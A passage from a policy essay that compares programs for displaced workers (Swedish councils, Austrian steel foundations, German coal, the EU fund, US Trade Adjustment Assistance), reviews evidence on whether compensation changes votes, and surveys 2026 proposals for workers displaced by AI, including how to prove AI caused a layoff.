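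The bigger weakness is that workers depend on their employer to ask for the aid. A company close to bankruptcy may be unable to pay its share, and a healthy one may not want to do the paperwork. The union federation industriAll Europe, which supported helping workers before layoffs, had complained about the fund's "long and bureaucratic" application process. The new rules also expire at the end of 2027, so companies have little time to learn how to use them.

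### Why some programs reach more workers

| | Sweden | Austria | German coal | EU fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Mainly permanent staff covered by a collective agreement | Workers laid off by participating steel firms | Hard-coal workers, with early retirement from 50 or 57 | Workers in large layoffs for which a government applies |
| Who pays | Employers, partly through smaller pay rises | Firms, remaining workers, trainees and taxpayers | Taxpayers | The EU and national governments, or employers for help before layoffs |
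| When help begins | At notice | On leaving the firm | Before the mine closes | Usually after the layoff |
| Reach | Most employees are covered | 12% of eligible workers joined | Nearly all miners | 59% in approved cases, but few layoffs lead to an application |
| How long it lasted | Since 1974 | Since 1987 | Until the mines closed in 2018 | Since 2007, with current rules ending in 2027 |

The programs differ most in who has to act before a worker can get help. In Sweden, a layoff is enough to bring in the council. The EU fund helps only if a government applies, and usually none does. The fund stopped requiring proof of what caused the layoffs in 2021, but a government still has to apply. TAA required both an application and proof of cause.

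Starting early also makes workers easier to reach. A counselor who visits a workplace before the layoffs can meet everyone affected in an afternoon. According to the Commission's evaluation, some governments struggled to reach workers afterward because privacy rules kept them from getting contact details. In one case in Catalonia, help began two years after the application, and only 93 of the 450 workers the government had planned to help took part.

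Austria's experience shows that easy entry does not guarantee high enrollment. Steelworkers there did not have to prove why they had lost their jobs, but seven out of eight did not join a program that required a full working week of study. Miners who were old enough had only to stop working, and nearly all did. A program may therefore reach many workers because it requires little of them. The Austrian foundation reached the smallest share of its workers but has the strongest evidence that it improved their careers.

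### Unions, temporary workers and paying people to stop work

The Swedish councils would be difficult to copy in a country with weak unions. Collective agreements cover about nine in ten Swedish employees but only about 7 percent of private-sector workers in the United States. An American government could charge employers a similar 0.3 percent and hire counselors itself, but it would lack a union representative in each workplace to negotiate layoffs and tell workers about the help.

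Winter-Ebmer points out that the Austrian model also needs an employer that stays in business, because a bankrupt company cannot finance a foundation. The area must have enough schools and training places too. Some Austrian union officials objected that the foundation made it too easy for companies to shed workers. The foundation cost the steel companies at most $1,443 for each person they laid off, which Winter-Ebmer considers a low price for avoiding strikes.

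Programs based on collective agreements tend to protect people who already have secure jobs. A Swedish office worker with ten years' service gets a counselor, while a temporary colleague may have had to rely on the public employment service. The EU fund is less restrictive. It helps self-employed people who have lost their business in a major restructuring, and the 2026 rules cover employees on any type of contract.

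The objection to the coal agreement is that it paid experienced people to stop working, in some cases at 50, when many could have done other jobs for another 15 years. This was expensive for taxpayers and wasted skills. Early retirement was easier to defend for miners because their work had often damaged their health and they lived in places with few other employers. The agreement also depended on having an aging workforce and eleven years to close the industry. A 30-year-old would have needed decades of payments before reaching a pension.

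## Whether compensation changes votes and demands for protection

TAA reached too few workers to offset the damage from trade, but it may still have protected some politicians from blame. In most cases researchers have studied, compensation reduced the votes a government lost over economic harm without winning it new ones. The exception is Spain, where the governing party negotiated the closure of coal mines, paid compensation and gained votes in the mining towns.

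### Trade layoffs and the 2004 election

*Costly Jobs* (2011), by the political scientist Yotam Margalit, uses petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to measure trade layoffs, because unemployment figures do not separate people who lost their jobs to imports from other unemployed people. Between 1996 and 2004, workers filed 22,287 petitions covering about 2.1 million people, according to Cambridge University's *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011). The petitions came from about half of the 3,111 counties in the study.

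President George W. Bush lost support in 2004 in places where people had lost jobs to foreign competition. Voters reacted more strongly to these losses than to other job losses, and most strongly when employers had moved the jobs abroad. Margalit estimated that Bush lost one vote for every 7.1 jobs lost to foreign competition, or about 180,000 votes in total. But about half of voters had already opposed Bush in 2000 and had no support to withdraw. Among the rest, he lost closer to one vote for every 3.5 jobs.

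The layoffs reduced Bush's national vote share by only about 0.2 percentage points. Margalit's article, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, suggests that the gains from trade probably won back as many votes as the layoffs lost. But the drop exceeded four points in the hardest-hit counties, and in Wisconsin, which Bush narrowly lost, it was larger than the swing he needed to win.

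Bush lost fewer votes where the government had certified more of the affected workers for aid, and more votes where it had turned down a greater share of them. Bush's own Labor Department made these decisions, and it could have produced this pattern by approving more petitions in counties that already favored him, even if the aid won him no votes. Leibenluft reports that Margalit checked for this and found that higher denial rates in Democratic-leaning counties did not explain the result.

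Officials could still have favored certain industries. Economists have found that petitions for certification were more likely to succeed in industries with high tariffs, which are often a sign of political influence.

Another difficulty is that denied workers were less likely than approved ones to have lost their jobs to trade. By Margalit's own findings, voters should have punished Bush less for the denied workers' layoffs, so this difference would tend to hide the benefit of aid. A more worrying possibility is that counties with strong unions or capable state offices got more petitions approved and also recovered faster for other reasons. Bush might then have lost fewer votes there even without TAA.

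### Tariff requests and the 2016 election

Aid might also reduce demands for tariffs. Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, describe a case in which President Gerald Ford had to choose between the two. By April 1976, a federal trade commission had found unanimously that imports were seriously injuring American shoemakers, and five of its six members had recommended protection. Ford refused it and instead promised the workers quick consideration for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). This did not satisfy the industry for long, and the next year President Jimmy Carter negotiated limits on shoe imports from Taiwan and South Korea.

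Kim and Pelc matched 25 years of requests for trade protection to the counties they came from. Counties with a history of successful petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) made fewer requests for protection than other counties with similar exposure to imports. The pattern also held within the steel industry, which often asks for extra duties on imports it considers unfairly cheap.

Successful petitions for aid might go with fewer tariff requests simply because factories in those places have closed, leaving fewer companies and unions to ask for tariffs. If so, rejected petitions should also go with fewer requests, since they follow layoffs too, but Leibenluft reports that they did not have the same effect. Closures could still explain the difference, because imports may have closed more factories in the places where petitions succeeded. The requests also come mainly from companies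 and unions, so they are only indirect evidence about voters.

The Cato Institute, a free-market research organization, found Kim and Pelc's result surprising because it considers TAA a failure at buying support for trade. Kim and Pelc compare counties with each other, while Cato judges the country as a whole, so they could both be right if the program softened opposition where it paid but paid in too few places. Similarly, in a theoretical model by Bowen, Broz and Rosendorff, a country retreats from free trade when imports are high and payments to those who lose from trade are low. They suggest that low payments partly explain the American turn to protectionism in the late 2010s.

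Ritchie and You's *Trump and trade* (2021) tests for the same effect in votes for a protectionist candidate. Counties where the government approved a higher share of TAA petitions gave Donald Trump slightly less support in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election. In the general election, voters may have been crediting the Democratic government for the aid. That explanation fits the primary less well, because all the candidates were Republicans, so aid may also have made Trump's message on trade less appealing. But this is a correlation across counties, and those with higher approval rates may have differed in other ways.

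Kim and Pelc found that successful petitions for aid helped Democratic candidates. But in 2004, successful petitions seem to have protected a Republican president. Aid may therefore benefit incumbents of either party, though it may benefit Democrats more often.

*Free Trade Attitudes and the Vote* (Hertling and Bisbee, 2023) gives reason to doubt that trade layoffs decide many votes. It combined TAA applications with repeated surveys of the same 5,900 American adults between 2011 and 2020. People more exposed to trade layoffs became more protectionist, but this change had little or no relationship to how they voted for president, even in 2016. If the finding is right, compensation could win back few votes. But a survey of that size could not detect a shift as small as Margalit's 0.2 points. People might also punish a president for local layoffs without changing their minds about trade.

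### When aid comes late or reaches only some people

In *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, Balcazar and Lee (2025) tested whether the speed of aid affects votes. In 2009 the Labor Department took an average of 153 days to decide a TAA petition, nearly four times the legal limit. Balcazar and Lee compared counties that happened to get slow investigators with counties that got fast ones, much as Hyman had compared lenient and strict investigators.

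In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, an extra delay of about 100 days in deciding a petition raised Trump's share of the 2016 vote by about three points. The effect was similar whether the department approved or denied the petition. In surveys, a delay of about 72 days increased disapproval of the president among union members by 4.4 points. Delays had no clear effect on opinions of senators, House members or governors, or on non-members' opinion of the president. Balcazar and Lee think unions mattered because they spread the news. Local representatives told the two researchers that members discussed government benefits at meetings, at work and in group chats.

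This is the strongest design of the TAA voting studies, because neither workers nor local politicians chose the investigator. But assignment was not fully random, because the department considered investigators' experience with a company or industry as well as their workload. The estimate also seems too large. In 2004, Bush lost about four points from the layoffs themselves only in the hardest-hit counties, and it would be odd if a slow decision about aid had almost as large an effect.

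The government compensated farmers quickly in 2018, after China and other countries answered Trump's tariffs with their own. The administration announced the payments in July and started making them in September, before the midterm elections. Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024), in *Did Trump's trade war impact the 2018 election?*, found that Republican candidates for the House of Representatives lost support in the counties that the foreign tariffs hit hardest. The payments offset only part of this drop, though a substantial part in the counties that received the most money. Payments were based on what farmers grew, so the counties that received the most were often those with the largest losses, which makes the effects of the tariffs and the payments hard to separate. The farmers were also still in business, unlike workers who have lost their jobs.

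A ban on older diesel cars in Milan, Italy, shows how people vote when a policy costs them money but compensates only some of them. The city's center-left mayor announced the ban in July 2018, and the right-wing populist party Lega campaigned against it. Owners of the banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17 percent of a typical resident's annual income.

Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, surveyed 1,073 Milan car owners about how they had voted in the 2019 European Parliament election. They focused on diesel cars in the emissions class Euro 4, which the ban covered. It did not cover Euro 4 petrol cars, or any cars in the newer class Euro 5. Their estimate can be written as

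effect of the ban = (diesel Euro 4 − petrol Euro 4) − (diesel Euro 5 − petrol Euro 5)

where each term is the share of owners who voted for Lega. Subtracting the second difference removes any general tendency of diesel drivers to vote differently from petrol drivers.

Owning a banned car made people 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, which 24.4 percent of those surveyed supported. The ban began in October 2019, five months after the election, so the owners were reacting to a loss they expected. The mayor's party did not measurably lose votes among these owners. About half of those who switched to Lega had previously voted for minor parties.

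Owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely to switch to Lega than people whose cars were unaffected. Colantone and colleagues do not claim that the money caused this. Owners had to apply for it, and those who disliked the mayor may have chosen not to. The first round was open only to households with low incomes. The survey, conducted in January 2021, also counted anyone who had received money by then, so some were paid only after the election. They may have voted as they did because they expected the money, or for unrelated reasons.

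### Paying afterward or preparing in advance

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential votes in US counties. The study found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though it estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

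If voters treat job losses the same way, an official gains little by warning of them and preparing. The warning alarms people immediately, and the preparation costs money. The workers whom preparation helps most never lose their jobs, so they may not realize that the government helped them. Workers compensated after a layoff know what they lost and who paid them. An official who cares only about votes would therefore say little before layoffs and compensate workers generously afterward.

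The comparison with disasters has limits. Few people blame a president for a hurricane, but a worker who blames the government for a layoff may see the payment as the least it owes. Preparedness spending was also much smaller than relief spending, so any votes it won would have been harder to detect. And presidents may have sent more relief to places where they already expected to do well.

### Spain's agreement with its coal miners

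In Spain, voters seem to have rewarded a plan before the job losses happened. Under European Union rules, uncompetitive coal mines could keep their subsidies only if they closed by the end of 2018. The Socialist government that took office that June negotiated for six weeks with mining companies, unions and regional governments. In October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019, eliminating 1,677 jobs.

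Miners over 48 or with 25 years' service could retire early. Younger miners would receive €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year of service, and retraining. The government promised €250 million in support and investment for the mining areas through 2027. That is about €150,000 per lost job, though much of it was for new businesses and environmental restoration. At the same rate, aid for 100,000 workers would cost €15 billion.

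In *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (2023), Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino compared 108 coal-mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. Support for the Socialists had followed similar trends in both groups since 2008. Between the 2016 and April 2019 elections, the party's vote share rose by about 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. The gain was modest, but the researchers point out that a government closing a town's main industry would normally expect to lose votes there.

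The extra gain was no larger in municipalities with more miners, which suggests that payments to individual miners were not the main reason. The gain was larger in Asturias, where 31 percent of mine workers belonged to unions, than in León and Teruel, where about 20 percent did. Unions had held local meetings to explain the deal, and coal union representatives publicly endorsed the Socialists before the election. But Asturias differs from the other two provinces in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that unions caused the larger gain.

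Other things could also have changed in mining areas between 2016 and 2019, such as the parties' campaign spending there. The miners also had little bargaining power, because their industry already depended on subsidies that were about to end. Voters could see the Socialists as managing a closure that was coming anyway. A government that encouraged a profitable industry to replace its workers would probably find it harder to present itself as their ally.

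### Whether voters believe the promise

Spain voted before the mines closed and before most of the money arrived, so the Socialists gained from a promise. Voters had reasons to believe it. The government had put the agreement into law three months before the election, and the unions had signed it. Negotiators also told the researchers that they respected the minister's openness about wanting to close the mines sooner than they preferred. The Socialists were the only political party in the deal, so a town that wanted the money had a reason to keep them in office. Some people may therefore have voted for the party to secure future payments, in which case it could lose their votes if the money did not come.

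American workers had less reason for confidence. A government that promises aid to get a trade law passed needs workers' support much less after the vote. TAA approved nobody in its first six years. Leibenluft adds that later aid for coal miners and timber workers also began as a way to settle a political dispute and that such programs have rarely received enough money. He suggests that a sense of broken promises may have worsened the backlash against trade.

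Balcazar and Lee offer some evidence for this. Among union members, a delay of about 103 days in TAA decisions reduced trust in government by nine points, mainly because more of them came to think the government wastes money. If late aid always has this effect, each badly run program makes the next promise harder to believe. But none of these studies measured whether displaced workers had believed a promise of aid.

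### What successful compensation had in common

Compensation seems to have helped governments politically when it was prompt, visible, widely received and negotiated with the people affected. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

| Condition | Evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Slow TAA decisions raised Trump's vote where unions were strong | Tested, for one program |
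| Widely received | Bush lost fewer votes where more applicants got aid, and the largest farm payments offset more of the Republicans' losses | Partly tested |
| Visible | Delays mattered most where unions could spread the news, and Spain's coal-region newspapers covered the agreement heavily | Mostly inferred |
| Negotiated | The Socialists gained votes after a deal with the miners' unions | Inferred from one case |

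The evidence on whether aid must reach many workers is partial, because the TAA studies measure the share of applicants who were approved. They leave out displaced workers who never applied, who may have been the angriest. Negotiation is the least certain condition, because every mining municipality in the Spanish study came under the same agreement. To test it, researchers would need to compare these municipalities with similar towns that received the same money without negotiation.

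No study separates the effect of admitting job losses from the effect of compensating workers for them. Spain's government did both at once, and the American studies do not measure what officials said, so a government that paid promptly without admitting the losses might have done just as well.

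## Plans for workers displaced by AI

By December 2026, the British government was paying for AI research and training, but its list of measures included no extra income support for people who lose their jobs to AI. Members of the US Congress had proposed such support, to be funded by taxes on AI companies and data centers, but Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

### What governments already fund

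In November, Andrew Western told a fellow Labour member that there was little evidence of AI replacing workers, and he also listed what the British government was doing about AI and work. According to UK Parliament, the 2026 budget included £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute, meant to help the government respond to shocks in the labor market. The institute will do research and will not pay or train displaced workers. But if it publishes its findings, ministers will have less excuse for vague or overconfident claims about job losses.

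Every British adult can take free AI courses through the AI Skills Boost program, whether or not they have lost a job. The program aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030, roughly three in ten of the workforce. Open access avoids disputes about who qualifies, but a laid-off bookkeeper may need a new occupation more than a course in using AI.

Ministers are developing apprenticeships and AI placements for young people under the Jobs Guarantee, which offers subsidized work after a long period of unemployment. These could help young people affected by the slowdown in entry-level hiring, though not soon after they graduate. The government also expects data centers it helps to offer young people paid apprenticeships.

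Since April 2025, Singapore's SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme has paid people who lose their jobs involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months, starting at up to S$1,500 a month and falling to S$750. Recipients must have earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average and must keep looking for work or training, but they do not have to prove that they lost their jobs to technology. The earnings limit saves the government money but excludes many of the better-paid office workers whom AI may displace.

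The United States has no federal program specifically for workers displaced by AI. These workers can claim unemployment insurance, and the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal training law, covers laid-off workers without requiring proof that trade or technology was the cause. But in 2019 The Century Foundation, a progressive research institute, put spending under that law at only $2,861 per participant, compared with $13,000 for training under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) told the Labor Department to use available funds to retrain workers displaced by AI, but it did not create a new benefit.

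### Bills in Congress

*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, counted six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mainly aimed to collect better data and support training. GovAI questioned whether anyone could reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether training programs could expand fast enough if job losses came quickly. Several later bills would also provide income or jobs.

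Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) in October with fellow Democrats Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it, but the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls it draft legislation.

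Wyden's plan would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment insurance by January 2028. Weekly benefits would be 75 percent of a worker's average earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. In a state with an average wage of $1,200 a week, the lowest permitted maximum would be $800. Under that maximum, a clerk who had earned $1,000 a week would receive $750, while a programmer who had earned $2,000 would receive $800, or 40 percent of the old wage.

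Workers could get these benefits without proving that AI caused their job loss, and a separate jobseeker's allowance would cover gig workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5 percent, more than twice the November 2026 rate, so AI could put many people out of work without triggering the full extension.

The plan would also create "Transition Wages" for workers who are retraining after being displaced by AI. The committee's announcement does not explain how workers would show that AI had displaced them. Wyden has proposed a tax on data center operators to help pay for aid to workers.

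In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, predicted significant white-collar job losses within two to five years. His *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, introduced that month, would mainly pay for training. It would give priority to groups such as unemployed people, workers whose hours or pay had fallen, and recent graduates facing a weak job market. Workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of their situation. The bill would offer wage insurance only through pilot projects, despite its good results among older workers.

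Some students would pay a third of the cost of their course when they enrolled and another third if they dropped out. The program is meant to get people back to work, yet a displaced worker who left a $6,000 course to take a job would have to pay another $2,000, for a total of $4,000.

Warner's bill would raise the money by stopping owners of AI data centers from deducting the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income in the first year. They could still deduct it over several years, so much of the money would be tax paid earlier rather than extra tax. The Labor Department could spend the money only after Congress approved it, and the program would end after five years. The White House never set up TAA's trust fund, so this program might never get its money either.

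Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes another trust fund, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the bill in September. One supporter quoted in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) says that it would fund training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose jobs "through no fault of their own". That phrase suggests that the aid would not be limited to workers displaced by AI. Another supporter, Erika McEntarfer, had found little evidence of significant AI job losses so far. Her support is consistent with that finding, because a government can prepare for losses before they appear in the data.

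Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposes creating jobs instead of paying benefits. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes his plan to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, to pay for work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The jobs would be full-time and include health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which lists the bill as introduced. Because the help would be a job, officials would not need to investigate how people lost their previous ones.

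Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would benefit everyone. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* says that the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their equity. It cites Alaska's public fund, which paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Displaced workers would not have to prove anything to receive a similar payment, but it would replace very little of their salaries.

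Any of these bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the prospects for new versions, but President Trump could veto them.

### Proposals from AI companies

AI companies' own proposals are less detailed than the bills. Amodei suggested to Axios in 2025 that the government could take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of an AI model and redistribute it. On revenue of $100 billion, that would raise $3 billion, or $15,000 each for 200,000 displaced workers. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025) listed token taxes and a version of TAA for AI displacement as options for debate. The TAA option would bring back the problem of proving what caused a job loss.

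Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promoted universal basic compute, which would give everyone a share of computing power to use or sell. Nobody would have to prove that they had lost a job to AI. Leicht doubts that voters would find it an attractive substitute for a job, since few people think of computing power as useful to them.

### Proving that AI was the cause

Employers often cut jobs gradually and for several reasons, which makes it hard to prove that AI displaced a particular worker. Suppose an insurance company has 200 employees, including 60 claims clerks who each handle 1,000 claims a year. The company introduces AI software that lets each clerk handle 1,200, and it freezes hiring. Over the next year, 20 employees, including 14 clerks, retire or leave for other jobs and are not replaced. Business then slows, and claims fall from 60,000 a year to 48,000. The company dismisses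 ten people, including six clerks, and says it has to cut costs.

| What changed | Clerks needed | Clerks left after the freeze | Clerks dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 60,000 ÷ 1,200 = 50 | 46 | 0 |
| Slowdown only | 48,000 ÷ 1,000 = 48 | 46 | 0 |
| Both | 48,000 ÷ 1,200 = 40 | 46 | 6 |

Six clerks lost their jobs because of the combination of AI and the slowdown, neither of which would have led to any dismissals alone. The company is telling the truth about costs but leaving out half of the explanation.

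The wording of a test of cause would determine whether the clerks passed it. If AI had to be the main cause, they would probably fail, because the slowdown alone reduced the number of clerks needed by 12 and AI alone reduced it by 10. A 2018 bill from Senator Joe Donnelly and three other Democrats had a looser test. As The Century Foundation describes it, workers could qualify if their employer's shift to technology had contributed meaningfully to their job losses. The clerks could pass that test, but only after an investigator had examined the company's records.

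In 2019, the Century Foundation proposed an additional route to aid. An independent board would publish an annual list of occupations losing an unusual number of jobs, largely because of automation. Anyone laid off from a listed occupation could apply individually at a local office. The board would still have to judge the cause of job losses, but once a year for a whole occupation instead of after every layoff. This would help when thousands of companies each cut one or two bookkeepers, too few for a group petition to make sense.

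The other four people the insurance company dismissed were three salespeople and a recruiter, who had little to do once hiring stopped. The table is based on the assumption that the list includes claims clerks but not recruiters or salespeople.

| | Proof that AI contributed | Occupation list | All displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dismissed clerks | Probably, after an investigation | Yes | Yes |
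| Dismissed recruiter | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Three dismissed salespeople | Probably not | No | Yes |
| 20 people who left by choice | No | No | No |
| People the company would have hired | No | No | No |

The list is quicker than an investigation but less accurate. It would include a claims clerk whose employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI and exclude the recruiter, whose job AI may have helped to eliminate. An annual list could also fall behind if AI improved quickly.

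All three rules leave out people the company would otherwise have hired, even though the strongest evidence of harm so far concerns young people who cannot start their careers. Warner's bill could reach some of them, because it would give priority to recent graduates and entry-level workers even if they had not been laid off.

### Aid for AI displacement or for all job loss

The best argument for giving aid only to workers displaced by AI is cost. If AI displaced 100,000 of the roughly 2.5 million Americans who lose their jobs this way each year, giving $10,000 to each worker displaced by AI would cost $1 billion, compared with $25 billion for all displaced workers. The saving would shrink as AI's share of displacement grew. If AI caused half of all displacement, covering everyone would cost only twice as much, and the government would not have to pay investigators to decide which workers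 AI had displaced.

Fairness can be an argument for or against giving extra help to workers displaced by AI. A government that encourages companies to adopt AI arguably owes something to the people who lose their jobs as a result. Leibenluft also accepts that these workers may have more trouble finding new jobs if AI has reduced demand for their skills across the economy. But he thinks it would be perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason".

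Aid for all displaced workers would usually be faster than targeted aid, because workers would only have to show that they had lost their jobs. To speed up targeted aid, OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* recommends that states require employers to disclose AI layoffs, as New York does, and suggests that state programs could enroll displaced workers automatically. But no employer cited AI on New York's form in its first year, so a program that relied on the form would have enrolled nobody.

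It is harder to say which kind of aid would win more political support. Members of parliament rarely mention compensation when they discuss AI and work, though fear of AI may finally put it on the agenda. A targeted program also gives politicians an obvious industry to tax. But more people would defend a program for everyone, whereas TAA's recipients were too few and scattered to save it. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes building support by having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. This could also help workers learn about their benefits, as it does in Sweden, but most American workers have little contact with a union.

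Governments also have to decide how much to spend before they know how many jobs AI will take. GovAI warns that overreacting could waste money and underpreparing could leave workers without support. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that governments should act despite this uncertainty. Aid for workers displaced for any reason is less likely to be wasted, because it would still be useful if AI never caused large job losses.

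Leibenluft proposes using concern about AI to improve aid for everyone, then adding extra help for workers with special difficulties. Wyden's plan has roughly this structure, with better unemployment insurance for all and Transition Wages for those displaced by AI. TAA's history supports this approach. If the government were slow or wrong in deciding whether AI caused a job loss, the worker would still get basic benefits and would miss only the extra help.

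### Steering AI toward assisting workers

Leibenluft also wants governments to prevent some displacement by supporting technology that complements workers and by reducing tax incentives to replace them. For example, an American employer owes $3,825 in payroll tax on a $50,000 salary but no payroll tax on software that does the same work.

One objection is that officials cannot reliably tell which uses of AI will assist workers. The insurance company's software assisted its clerks by letting each handle 20 percent more claims, but it also contributed to six of them losing their jobs. If better service had instead attracted 20 percent more business, the company would have had 72,000 claims and needed all 60 clerks. An official would have had to predict the company's sales to know in advance whether the software would protect or eliminate jobs.

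Leicht adds that AI developers have strong commercial reasons to build systems that work independently, and that a country pushing them in another direction could end up with worse AI. He still favors research and incentives for AI that assists people.

The distinction between assisting and replacing workers has some value, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment declined mainly where people used AI to automate tasks. But researchers could see that pattern only after employers had adopted the technology. Lower payroll taxes would encourage employers to keep workers without requiring officials to judge each use of AI, though the government would have to replace the lost revenue.
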